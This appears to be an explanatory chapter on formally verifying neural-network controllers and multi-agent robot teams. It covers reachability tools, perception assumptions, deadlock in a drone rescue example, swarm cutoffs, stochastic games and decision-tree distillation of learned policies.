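An annual competition compares tools for closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 problems, the same ones as in 2025. The organisers want to show what is possible and deliberately don't rank the tools. Three of the problems give an idea of the scale:

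| Problem | Network | Requirement | Network decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 units | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows down | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers | Keep four variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds | 20 |
| Small car | 1 hidden layer of 500 units | Reach a target position, heading and speed within 10 seconds | 50 |

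The starting sets are small. In the third problem, the car's two coordinates may each vary by 0.05, and its heading and speed by 0.01. Covering every position from which a rescue robot might start would take a great many such sets.

The tools also differ in what they prove. In the competition's problems, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant between readings. Immrax assumes the controller responds continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the requirement, CORA checks that run with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a false violation. If none does, it tries to prove the requirement.

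CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier for single networks. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe a vehicle's motion by a polynomial plus a bounded error, so it keeps some of the dependence that unrelated intervals lose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) goes further with CLIPPER, a tool that represents all the time steps as one large graph. Some nodes are the network's units, and others are nonlinear parts of the vehicle's motion, such as the sine of an angle, which CLIPPER encloses between linear bounds. If the bounds on the final state are too loose, CLIPPER can split a unit into its "on" and "off" cases, or split a state's range at some time step to tighten the bounds on the motion.

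Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they describe scalability as the central obstacle and say that the best existing tools can't handle the networks and motion of practical autonomous systems. Their model also advances in discrete time steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre per step, so a collision with a thin mast could go undetected between two safe states. Engineers would have to enlarge the mast in the model by the distance the drone can travel in a step, or use a tool that also bounds the motion between steps.

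The networks that control recent robots are much harder to analyse. Manganaris and colleagues write that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, while the best learned robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Some researchers have begun to apply reachability analysis to such networks. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come partly from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilities that hold only for short periods. For a rescue team, this is a good reason to keep the learned part of a safety-critical loop small, even if a larger network would give smoother flight.

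### Modelling the errors of a camera

In the problems described so far, the network receives the state as a short list of numbers. The rescue drone's network receives camera images, and no one has exact equations that turn the drone's position, the light and the smoke into pixels. One solution is to treat the camera and the network as a single block that takes the true position and returns an estimate of it. The verifier then needs only a model of the block's errors.

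In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use such a model for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The researchers divided the distance into three bands, with the central band extending 2.7 metres to either side of the line. They then ran the network on 11,108 pictures and counted how often it returned each band.

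| True position | Estimated left | Estimated centre | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

The network is accurate when the aircraft is in the centre and inaccurate when it has strayed, which is when a correct estimate matters most. If most test pictures showed the aircraft near the line, an overall accuracy figure would hide this. With these percentages and similar ones for the heading, a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

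Fog would change the percentages. The model also draws each error independently given the true position, so it can underestimate long runs of errors.

For each true position, the method in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) looks for a set of estimates that keeps the agent safe. It proves safety on the assumption that every estimate falls in its set, then samples in a simulator to estimate how often the real camera and network satisfy this assumption. Hsieh applied the method to a lane-following car, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and a formation of drones. The method needs a true value to compare with each estimate, and a simulator can supply one for the position of a landing pad.

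### Deriving what the camera must get right

As with the detector's tolerable miss rate, engineers can also start from the requirement and derive what the estimates must satisfy. In the landing loop, suppose the drone must stay within 1 metre of the centre line. The condition $-1 \leq x - 0.5\,\hat{x} \leq 1$ is equivalent to

$$2x - 2 \;\leq\; \hat{x} \;\leq\; 2x + 2.$$

When the drone is 1 metre to the right of the line, the network may place it anywhere from on the line to 4 metres to the right. This is the weakest assumption on perception. Every network that satisfies it keeps the drone within the limit, and every network that keeps the drone within the limit satisfies it in all the states that the drone reaches.

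Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such assumptions automatically for models with finitely many states. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. Their method has five steps:

1. Check the controller and the aircraft's motion with perfect estimates, which exposes faults that have nothing to do with vision. The taxiing model passed.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, and find every way in which the aircraft can break a limit.
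3. Work backwards and mark as lost every state from which the next movement can break a limit before another estimate arrives.
4. Group together the states that the same sequence of estimates can lead to, and mark the whole group as lost if any state in it is lost. This step is necessary because a monitor on the aircraft knows the estimates but not the true position.
5. Remove the lost groups. What remains describes every sequence of estimates that guarantees safety.

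Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is too far left. The controller turns right, and in the model the aircraft moves to the right-hand band and points to the right. It must now turn left, because going straight or turning further right would break a limit. Three estimates produce a left turn: "right-hand band, pointing right", "right-hand band, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". Only the first is correct, but the other two are harmless because they lead to the same command.

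Combined with the network's published percentages, this implies that its estimate in that position is completely correct only 31 percent of the time (0.602 × 0.516), but safe 74 percent of the time. The other 26 percent of estimates would take the aircraft past a limit at the next step. Counting every wrong estimate as a failure would therefore exaggerate the danger, and retraining would be more useful if it targeted the unsafe ones.

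The assumptions were small. With three bands for the distance, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The method never analyzes the network, so the network's size doesn't matter and the assumption remains valid if engineers retrain the network. If they change the controller, they must compute a new assumption.

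However, someone still has to show that the camera and network meet the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible because it would require a mathematical model of the camera and everything it might see. The result also depends on a simplified model of the aircraft, in which a single command can move it from one band to the next. If the real aircraft turns more slowly, the assumption may allow unsafe estimates.

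The researchers suggest using the assumption to test and train networks, and also as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the sequence of estimates violates the assumption. They used a model checker to confirm that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit in the model. They also calculated that the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. It did so for both versions of the network they tried, but more slowly for the more accurate one.

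In the model, stopping is immediate and harmless, which is reasonable on an empty taxiway. But a drone that rejects its estimate in mid-air still has to land, so its engineers would have to provide another way to find the pad, such as a radio beacon, and include the switch to it in the model.

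## Verifying how team members interact

The deadlock over the landing pad described at the beginning involved all three members of the rescue team. Two members can also deadlock if the drone can hand over its pictures only through a cable on the pad. The drone then can't deliver its report until it lands, and it lands only on a free pad. The ground robot is waiting on the pad and leaves only after it receives a report.

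Each rule is sensible on its own. The drone's rule prevents a collision, and the robot's rule keeps it out of sectors that nobody has photographed. The drone's battery rule, turning back with 4 units left, even has a proof. But when both members run together, the following can happen, even in still air (all numbers for the rescue team are illustrative):

| Step | Drone (distance, battery) | Ground robot |
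|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,4), turns back | On the pad, waiting for a report |
| 1 | (2,3) | On the pad, waiting |
| 2 | (1,2) | On the pad, waiting |
| 3 | (0,1), hovers because it cannot land | On the pad, waiting |
| 4 | (0,0), in the air with an empty battery | On the pad, waiting |

This run doesn't contradict the drone's proof, because the proof assumed a free pad on arrival and that assumption fails at step 3. The robot's program also assumes that a report will eventually come. Neither assumption can come true until the other one does. A model checker can find this fault only in a model that contains both the drone and the robot.

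Many tools look for deadlock by searching for states with no next step. That search would miss the problem at step 3, because the drone can still hover and use up a unit of battery. The verifier should therefore also check that a drone that arrives always lands eventually, $\Box(\mathit{arrived} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{landed})$.

Careful engineers can also miss deadlocks. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) mentions that Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, deadlocked during flight, although the mission still succeeded.

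### Late and lost messages

To fix this, the drone could send a low-battery warning by radio as it turns back, and the robot could leave the pad when it receives the warning. Suppose the warning takes one step to arrive and the robot takes two steps to clear the pad. The pad is then free three steps after the drone sends the warning, so turning back with 4 units is enough if the warning gets through.

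If the radio can lose messages, the drone should repeat the warning at every step. When the radio loses at most $\ell$ copies in a row, the pad is free after at most $3 + \ell$ steps. With $w$ wasted steps on the return flight, the drone must turn back with at least

$$\max(3 + w,\; 3 + \ell)$$

units. With one wasted step, 4 units are enough to tolerate one lost copy. If the radio can lose every copy, no threshold is enough.

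The engineers could instead have the robot leave the pad unless it holds a current permit from the drone. Each permit lasts only a short time, and the drone stops sending them when it turns back. If the last permit arrives just as the drone turns back, it must expire within two steps for the pad to be free by step 4. If a permit is lost, the robot only makes an unnecessary trip. Delay becomes the greater danger, because a permit that arrives late could keep the robot on the pad, so each permit should carry its expiry time.

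To verify either design, engineers can model the radio channel as another member of the team. At each step, the channel may deliver a message, hold it or drop it. If the model sets no limit on losses, the checker will find a run in which every warning is lost. Engineers often exclude such runs with a fairness assumption, which requires that a message sent repeatedly eventually arrives. This assumption is too weak for the drone, whose battery may run out before the message arrives.

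### The number of joint states

The three members together have up to 25,344 joint states. With four drones, the number is

$$132^4 \times 24 \times 8 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{10}.$$

At a million states per second, checking all of them would take about 16 hours for four drones and about three months for five. At 3.5 states per second, the speed of the largest satellite check on real agent code, checking four drones would take more than 500 years. This growth in the number of states with each added drone is called state explosion, and three techniques reduce it.

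**Symbolic representation** handles whole sets of states at once. The tool encodes each joint state in yes-or-no variables (40 for the team with four drones) and describes each set of states with a formula. "Drone 1 has an empty battery" is true in 5.3 billion joint states, but its formula contains only the variables for that battery. The tool starts with a formula for the starting states, repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, and stops when a step adds nothing.

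Many tools store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test one variable at a time and share identical parts. The order of the tests can greatly affect a diagram's size. Suppose the drone and the coordinator each keep a list of which of 20 sectors are finished. A diagram for "the lists agree" has 62 nodes if it compares the lists sector by sector. If it tests all of one list before the other, it needs a separate branch for every possible version of the first list and has 3,145,727 nodes.

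**Partial-order reduction** avoids exploring different orders of actions that don't affect each other. If six members each take one independent action, there are 6! = 720 possible orders, which pass through $2^6 = 64$ states. Checking one order is enough, and it passes through only seven states. The property being checked must not depend on the order either, so verifiers usually exclude the "next step" operator from the logic. The drone photographing sector 3 and the robot driving through sector 1 are independent, but landing on the pad and leaving it are not, so the technique saves less work when members interact a lot.

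**Symmetry reduction** uses the fact that identical members are interchangeable. With four identical drones, the tool needs to record only how many drones are in each state, not which ones. Differences between members quickly reduce the benefit:

| Four drones | Joint states to store | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 2.5 × 10^9 | 23 times |
| Two pairs of different makes | 1.5 × 10^10 | 4 times |
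| All different | 5.8 × 10^10 | None |

Even drones of the same make are no longer interchangeable if one has a newer detector or if the coordinator always lets drone 1 land first.

No combination of these techniques is likely to be fast for every team. In *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, Wareham (2022) studied robots that move on a grid with perfect sensors, no memory and no randomness. He proved that, if widely believed conjectures hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine whether a given team completes its task, even if all the robots are identical. This needed a proof because some problems with equally large search spaces do have fast algorithms.

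Wareham also considered choosing a team from a library of ready-made controllers when the team must finish within a limited number of steps. This problem is tractable if every robot has the same controller, since one can try each controller in turn, but it is intractable in general if the team has two types of controller. These are worst-case results for a simplified world, so a particular mixed team may still be easy to verify.

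### What each member can know

Interpreted systems are the standard mathematical model of a multi-agent system. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each local state, and a transition function that gives its next local state. The environment has the same four parts. A global state lists the local states of all the agents and the environment.

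This model also determines what an agent can know, because an agent can't tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both. In the original pad design, the robot's local state is "on the pad, no report" whether the drone is far away with a full battery or hovering above with one unit left. The robot therefore never knows that the drone is waiting. No program could make it leave only when the drone needs the pad, so the designers have to give it more information, such as the warning.

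After a warning arrives, the robot knows that the drone's battery is low, but the drone doesn't know that the warning arrived. The robot could send an acknowledgement, but the radio might lose that too, and however many acknowledgements they exchange, the sender of the last one won't know whether it arrived. The drone doesn't need this knowledge if it has a sensor that shows whether the pad is free.

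*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017) describes a symbolic model checker that can check properties about time, knowledge and strategies in such systems. In one application that Luckcuck and colleagues list, engineers translated a model of an autonomous underwater vehicle from restricted English, then checked it with MCMAS.

### Proofs for any number of members

A rescue service that wants to add drones without repeating the whole verification needs to know whether a property holds for every team size. As with neural agents in a closed loop, no algorithm can answer this in every case. If each agent stores one piece of a computer's memory, teams of increasing size can simulate a computation of any length.

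For some systems, however, there is a cutoff, a team size beyond which the verification result no longer changes. Checking every team up to that size is then enough to verify teams of any size. For example, two drones share one pad and start searching at the same time with full batteries. Each turns back with 4 units, and both can reach the pad with 1 unit left. One lands and charges for nine steps, while the other runs out of battery after one step. More drones would only lengthen the queue, so the battery rule fails for every team with at least two drones.

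Other properties have no cutoff. If robots permanently pair off to carry stretchers, "every robot eventually has a partner" can hold for every even number of robots but fails for every odd number. Kouvaros writes that in his group's analyses, systems without cutoffs often had impractical cycles, whose number of repetitions depended on the exact number of agents. He says there is strong empirical evidence that real systems have cutoffs.

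Whether an algorithm can find the cutoff depends on how the agents interact. Kouvaros reports that his group can always compute a cutoff when all agents act in step, and also when they act at different times but communicate only by broadcast. If agents also interact with the environment one at a time, as a drone does with a pad, the group's method needs further conditions, including that the environment never blocks such an interaction when there is only one agent.

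### A swarm that fails to stay together

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, applied a cutoff method to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm of identical robots together. A robot that loses contact with its neighbours turns round. When it regains contact, it turns left or right at random and carries on. The method has four steps:

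1. Model exactly only the robots that the property mentions. For a claim about each robot separately, one is enough, because all the robots are identical.
2. For the remaining robots, record only which states are occupied, not by how many robots. When one of them changes state, explore both possibilities: its old state is now empty, or other robots are still in it.
3. Check the property on this abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for every larger swarm.
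4. If it fails, the failure may be a result of the abstraction. Compare the abstract model with real swarms of increasing size until one of them can reproduce all its relevant behaviour without extra robots being able to block it. The size of that swarm is a cutoff. Then check each swarm up to that size directly.

The fourth step may never end, because some systems have no cutoff. For the alpha algorithm on a five-by-five grid, the search ended at three robots after about nine minutes. Checking the three-robot swarm took another 15 seconds.

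The property was that each robot knows it will be in contact with others again and again, for ever. It failed for one robot, held for two and failed for three, so it fails for every swarm of more than two robots. In the counterexample, two robots set off east together and the third goes west. The third loses contact and turns round, but it moves at the same speed as the other two and never catches up. (Kouvaros and Lomuscio set the contact threshold at two neighbours, but their counterexample treats a pair as connected, so the count seems to include the robot itself.)

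Direct checking would not have settled the question for all numbers of robots. The model had 423 states for one robot and 177,243 for three, and the check timed out at seven. The paper also gives 2.76 × 10^34 states for five robots, which is so much larger than expected from the other figures that it may be a misprint.

The result covers any number of robots, but only one grid and one radio range, and the model has no collision avoidance. It shows that the swarm can fail, but not how often. Real robots never move at exactly the same speed, so the third robot might eventually meet the others.

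In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked the narrower question of whether a particular property of a related algorithm, Beta, has an emergence threshold. This is a swarm size at and above which the property always holds, even if it fails in smaller swarms. For robots that move in step, their method always determines whether such a threshold exists. They calculated that checking 16 robots would settle, for all larger swarms, whether Beta eventually brings all the robots into one permanent cluster. The property fails at 16, so it fails in every larger swarm too. The result doesn't cover swarms of fewer than 16 robots, and they had not yet implemented the method as a tool.

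### Different roles, newcomers and faulty members

A mixed team needs a separate template for each role, such as drone or ground robot, and every member with that role is a copy of the template. Kouvaros describes an extension in which an agent can broadcast to everyone or to a single role, and members with different roles can interact in pairs. A cutoff then consists of one number per role. If the cutoff were three drones and two ground robots, the verifier would have to check 3 × 2 = 6 teams. The method helps only when several members share a template, because it generalises over the number of copies.

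In an open team, members can join or leave during a run. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) allow this at any moment and prove that verification is undecidable in general. Their proof uses the number of agents in a particular state as a counter, which falls whenever one of them leaves. They found one class of open systems for which an algorithm always gives an answer, and another for which a partial method works. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes the group's tools for unbounded and open teams as experimental.

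One of their examples shows what can go wrong when a member disappears. Trains share a tunnel, and a controller must let in only one at a time. The signal turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves. If a train drops out of the system while inside, it never takes its "exit" action, so the signal stays red forever. The same could happen to the rescue team if a drone lost contact after reserving the pad.

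An expiry time on the reservation would prevent this, but it could cause a collision. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest treating a device that loses its connection as having left the system, and their formulas count only members still in the system. But a drone without a radio connection may still be on the pad, so the model of a physical team should keep track of a vehicle's position after it loses contact.

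Members may also stay in the team but malfunction. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask whether a property survives if up to $n/\lambda$ (rounded down) of $n$ agents are faulty. They add a second template that does everything the normal one does but can also develop faults. For instance, a yes-or-no variable may flip or get stuck, and a number may drift up or down. The verifier can require that the property always holds despite the faults, or only that the team eventually recovers. The researchers used the method to find how large a proportion of faulty robots the alpha algorithm tolerates.

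With $\lambda = 4$, a swarm of 12 may contain three faulty robots, but the three-member rescue team may contain none, since 3/4 rounds down to zero. A ratio is also a poor measure for a team with only one coordinator, because a single fault there can stop the whole team. Engineers should instead specify how many faults the team must tolerate in each role. The fault templates are still useful here. For example, if the drone's pad sensor gets stuck at "occupied", the drone hovers over an empty pad until its battery runs out.

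### What a coalition can achieve

The checks described so far establish whether the members' existing programs work. A strategic formula is true if there are any programs with which a coalition of members could guarantee a result, such as the drone docking. If every member can see the whole global state, a model checker can decide this by working backwards, as synthesis does. It starts with the set of states where the drone has docked and repeatedly adds those from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the size of the model.

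Real team members see only part of the state, which can change the verification result. Suppose the drone and the robot both urgently need to charge, and there are two pads. The drone can reach only one of them, and the robot must choose now. If the robot knows which pad the drone can reach, it takes the other. If it doesn't know, it must choose the same pad whichever one the drone can reach, and in one of those two cases it takes the drone's pad. So no single strategy works in both cases, even though a good choice exists in each.

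A checker can no longer work backwards one state at a time, because the robot must make the same choice in all states that look the same to it. The checker may have to compare whole strategies instead. If the ground robot has 24 local states and five possible actions in each, it has $5^{24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$, strategies, even counting only those that use no memory. If the members' choices may also depend on everything they have observed so far, no algorithm can answer every question about what a coalition can achieve.

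A proof that assumes complete information can therefore overstate what the team can do. But a proof that the coalition can't succeed even when everyone sees everything still holds when they see less. In that case, no better program will help, and the engineers must change the hardware or the requirement.

### Games with chance

A stochastic game combines chance with players who make choices. In the repaired pad design, suppose the radio loses each warning independently with probability 0.2, and interference can also block one warning at the worst possible moment. Treating the interference as an opponent gives a probability that the team can guarantee.

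A warning frees the pad three steps after the drone sends it. A drone that turns back with $T$ units must land within $T$ steps, so only the first $T - 2$ warnings can help. Let $v(j)$ be the probability of success that the team can guarantee when $j$ useful warnings remain and the opponent hasn't yet blocked one. The opponent can block the next warning, which leaves $j - 1$ ordinary chances, or let it go ahead:

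$$v(j) = \min\bigl(1 - 0.2^{\,j-1},\;\; 0.8 + 0.2\,v(j-1)\bigr), \qquad v(1) = 0.$$

This gives the following values:

| Turn back with | Guaranteed probability that the drone lands | Steps left to search at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 units | 0.96 | 2 |
| 6 units | 0.992 | 1 |

If the rescue service demands a probability of at least 0.99, the drone must turn back with 6 units, which leaves one step for searching the furthest sector. Even 6 units may be too few, since rubble that blocks one warning will probably block the next. The permits described earlier may be the better design, because with them the drone's safety doesn't depend on a message getting through.

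PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, automates such calculations. An engineer describes the players, their possible moves and the probabilities, and the tool computes what a coalition can guarantee. Its standard games assume that all players see the whole state, so its results need the same caution as other strategic proofs.

Large swarms can also behave randomly without an opponent. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018) presents a method for finding properties that emerge within a limited time once a swarm is large enough. Lomuscio and Pirovano implemented the method using PRISM and tested it on an ant-inspired algorithm for covering an area.

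### Human members

Rescue teams usually include people, as do the planetary missions that Fisher and colleagues had in mind. Fisher and colleagues point out that people, unlike software agents, do not follow defined communication protocols. They proposed describing the people in a team with Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, which NASA's Ames Research Center had been developing since 1998.

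A Brahms model gives each person beliefs, activities, and rules about which beliefs lead to which activity. For example, a scientist who believes that a rover is looking for ice in a crater starts waiting for its data, and stops when they notice that the rover is about to drill. Because such a model resembles a program of beliefs and plans, the researchers hoped to translate Brahms models into a language that their agent model checker could handle. The 2005 paper outlines this approach but reports no results. Luckcuck and colleagues list a later short paper that translated Brahms models into agent code and model-checked the collaboration between an astronaut and a robot.

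In one of Fisher and colleagues' scenarios, a robot on Mars has orders to take panoramic pictures at two places. An astronaut interrupts and sends it to a third. The researchers want to verify that the robot stops its current task at once, takes the new picture in the right place, resumes its old tasks when the astronaut tells it to, and eventually delivers all three pictures. The last property depends on the astronaut as well as the robot. If the astronaut forgets to tell the robot to resume, it will never deliver the original two pictures, even though it has obeyed every instruction.

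A verifier can model a person as someone who may do anything at any time, including nothing. A safety property proved this way holds however the person behaves. But a liveness property that depends on the person acting will fail, because the model allows the person never to respond. A more detailed model, such as one written in Brahms, can rule this out, but the proof then covers only people who behave as the model describes, and a tired operator may not.

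For the rescue team, it makes sense to prove the safety properties with the unrestricted model and to state any assumption about human response times explicitly. If an operator must confirm each detection before the ground robot leaves the pad, an operator busy with another call could strand the drone, just as the missing report did. The robot should therefore clear the pad when the drone needs it and wait elsewhere for the confirmation.

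## Verifying teams whose members have learned to act

A model checker can read a state machine or a library of plans. But suppose the rescue service replaces the drone's mode controller and the ground robot's plans with neural networks that learned to work together in a simulator. Engineers usually train such teams by reinforcement learning. The members try actions, the team gains points for finding people and loses points for collisions, and training adjusts the networks to raise the score. A member's policy is the trained network that turns its observations into actions.

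### What learning adds when there are several agents

A learned policy may work only with the teammates it trained with. Suppose two ground robots meet in a narrow street. They avoid a collision if both keep right or if both keep left, and the two conventions score equally well. One training run might produce a pair that keeps right, and another a pair that keeps left. Each pair passes every check, but a robot from the first pair will collide with a robot from the second.

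For the same reason, retraining one member can invalidate results about the others. Suppose verifiers have shown that the drone lands in time, given how quickly the ground robot leaves the pad. Engineers then retrain the robot to save energy, and it leaves five seconds later. The drone hasn't changed, but the result no longer holds unless the engineers trained both members against a contract that fixes the robot's deadline.

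Learned messages are a further difficulty, because nobody decided what they mean. If the drone sends code 17 before most landings, an engineer might read it as "low battery", but the drone may also send it when it photographs smoke. A requirement that begins "whenever the drone reports a low battery" then has no clear starting point. It is safer to write requirements about physical facts, such as the battery level, which keep their meaning after retraining. (Teams of language models exchange ordinary words, which can also mislead.)

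Many policies also have a memory, since one picture shows only a small part of the district. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. The same picture can lead to different actions depending on these numbers, so the verifier has to treat them as part of the state. If each of four members stores 16 numbers, the team's state grows by 64 real numbers.

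Finally, each member's behaviour is part of what the others observe. Someone who takes over the ground robot can change what the drone observes without tampering with its pictures, by driving the robot to unusual places or sending unusual messages. Proofs about small pixel changes don't cover these changes. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned robot policies in general as poor at handling situations unlike their training and vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them.

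### Neural perception with written rules

One way to keep a team easier to check is to use networks only for perception and let written rules choose the actions. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues introduced a formal model of such teams, the neural interpreted system, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. It extends the interpreted systems that verifiers use for agents with written rules. Each agent's local state has a private part and a percept, which is the latest output of its network. For the rescue drone, the private part would be its mode and battery level, and the percept would be "person" or "no person". The system runs in rounds:

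1. Each agent chooses an action that its rules permit in its local state.
2. All the actions take effect together, changing the environment and the agents' private states.
3. Each agent's network reads the new state of the environment and produces a new percept.

As with a single neural agent, the group's tool VenMAS writes the rounds as a mixed-integer program and checks only a fixed number of steps, because unbounded questions are undecidable. A typical property is

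$$\langle\langle \mathit{own} \rangle\rangle X^k\,\mathit{safe},$$

which means that the agent *own* can act so that the system is safe after $k$ steps, whatever the other agents do within their rules.

Each of the two aircraft in the experiment ran its own copy of the collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS, which consisted of nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. The group's earlier study had assumed that the other aircraft flew level, but here both could climb and descend. Every second, each pilot had two permitted accelerations, giving four combinations per second and 1,024 over five seconds. The aircraft were considered safe if they were more than 100 feet apart vertically. At the start, the first was descending at 5 feet per second and the other was climbing at the same speed.

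The table gives the computing time for the single-program version of the method.

| Other aircraft starts | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 feet below | 0.04 s | 0.5 s | 303 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 10 feet above | 0.08 s | 4.2 s | 994 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 50 feet above | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.2 s | 9.6 s |
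| 90 feet above | 0.04 s | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 3.4 s | 9.2 s |

Splitting the problem into separate programs reduced the 303 seconds to 59, but no version could check more than three seconds ahead from the first two starting positions. With one aircraft under VerticalCAS's control, the same tool had checked ten seconds ahead. That study used smaller networks, though, so the second aircraft doesn't explain the whole difference.

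A negative result in this experiment can occur even if the networks have no fault. All four starting positions are already unsafe, so the experiment tests whether the pilot can escape in time. Even the strongest accelerations in the model would increase a 50-foot separation to only about 74 feet after one second, so the property for $k = 1$ must fail from that position whatever the networks advise.

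Positive results need caution too, because the method lets a pilot's choice depend on the whole state, including parts the pilot can't observe. This can overstate what the pilot could do, as in the earlier example with two landing pads.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

When a neural network chooses the actions, there are no written rules to check. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) use distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a network. They train a decision tree to imitate each network and then check the trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells, whose answers lead to an action.

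Their teams had three, five or seven identical drones on a 20 by 20 grid. The drones had up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets and could send each other any of 128 message codes. The method has four stages:

1. Compute 50 features from each drone's observations and messages, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range.
2. Train a tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. For five drones, the trees had about 1,800 questions each and chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of test cases. With the raw observations instead of the features, the figure was 78.2 percent.
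3. Translate the trees into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Each drone usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, at a rate estimated from test data.
4. Check the drones in pairs to avoid building the joint model of the whole team. The sum of the pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the probability of any collision, provided the pairs' probabilities are right. The model represents the other drones by average behaviour recorded in 1,000 runs of the same team.

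With five drones, 16 of the 18 properties met their limits, including all five safety properties. The check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Adding up the collision probabilities of all pairs becomes less useful in larger teams. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so even a probability of 0.03 percent per pair adds up to 1.35 percent, above the 1 percent limit.

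Discrete messages made verification easier. The researchers also tried two types of policy that exchange lists of real numbers, which they had to sort into 128 groups for PRISM. For these policies, the trees matched the networks in only about 85 percent of cases, and checking took roughly three times as long. All three types of policy completed the task about equally often, so a team designer might gain a lot by choosing discrete messages from the start.

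Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error in each pair's collision probability at 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so these errors could add up to 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1 percent limit, although Farooq and Iqbal claim that the total stays well below it. Five drones form ten pairs, and adding their possible errors to the estimate of 0.3 percent gives 1.1 percent, which is also over the limit.

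Two of the liveness results also appear to conflict. The paper reports a probability of at least 70 percent that the team captures at least three targets, but a probability of only 43.8 percent that it captures all of them. Since there are three targets and both results cover 200 steps, capturing at least three should be the same event as capturing all of them.

### What the trees show about the networks

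A proof about a tree applies to the network only if the two behave alike in every way that matters. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound. Let $\hat{p}$ be the tree's probability of failure, $\varepsilon$ the proportion of decisions on which the tree and the network differ, and $H$ the number of steps. The network's probability of failure then satisfies

$$p \leq \hat{p} + H\varepsilon.$$

The outcomes can differ only if the tree and the network disagree at least once, which happens with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. With $\hat{p} = 0.003$, $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the bound is about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless here, as the researchers acknowledge.

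A drone's tree and network that agree on 97.9 percent of decisions would agree throughout only about 1.4 percent of 200-step missions, if their disagreements were independent. Keeping the bound below 1 percent would require them to disagree on at most one decision in about 29,000.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulation. Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 missions and compared six of the 18 properties:

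| Property, five drones | Limit | Trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

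The safety results agree closely. But the simulation gives more direct evidence about the networks' collision rate than the trees do, and it could have been run without the trees. The comparison also leaves out two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in radio contact.

The trees are more useful for finding faults. An engineer can follow a tree's questions to a dangerous action, which is impossible with a network's weights. If PRISM finds a run of the trees that ends in a collision, the engineer can replay the situation with the networks to see whether they fail too.

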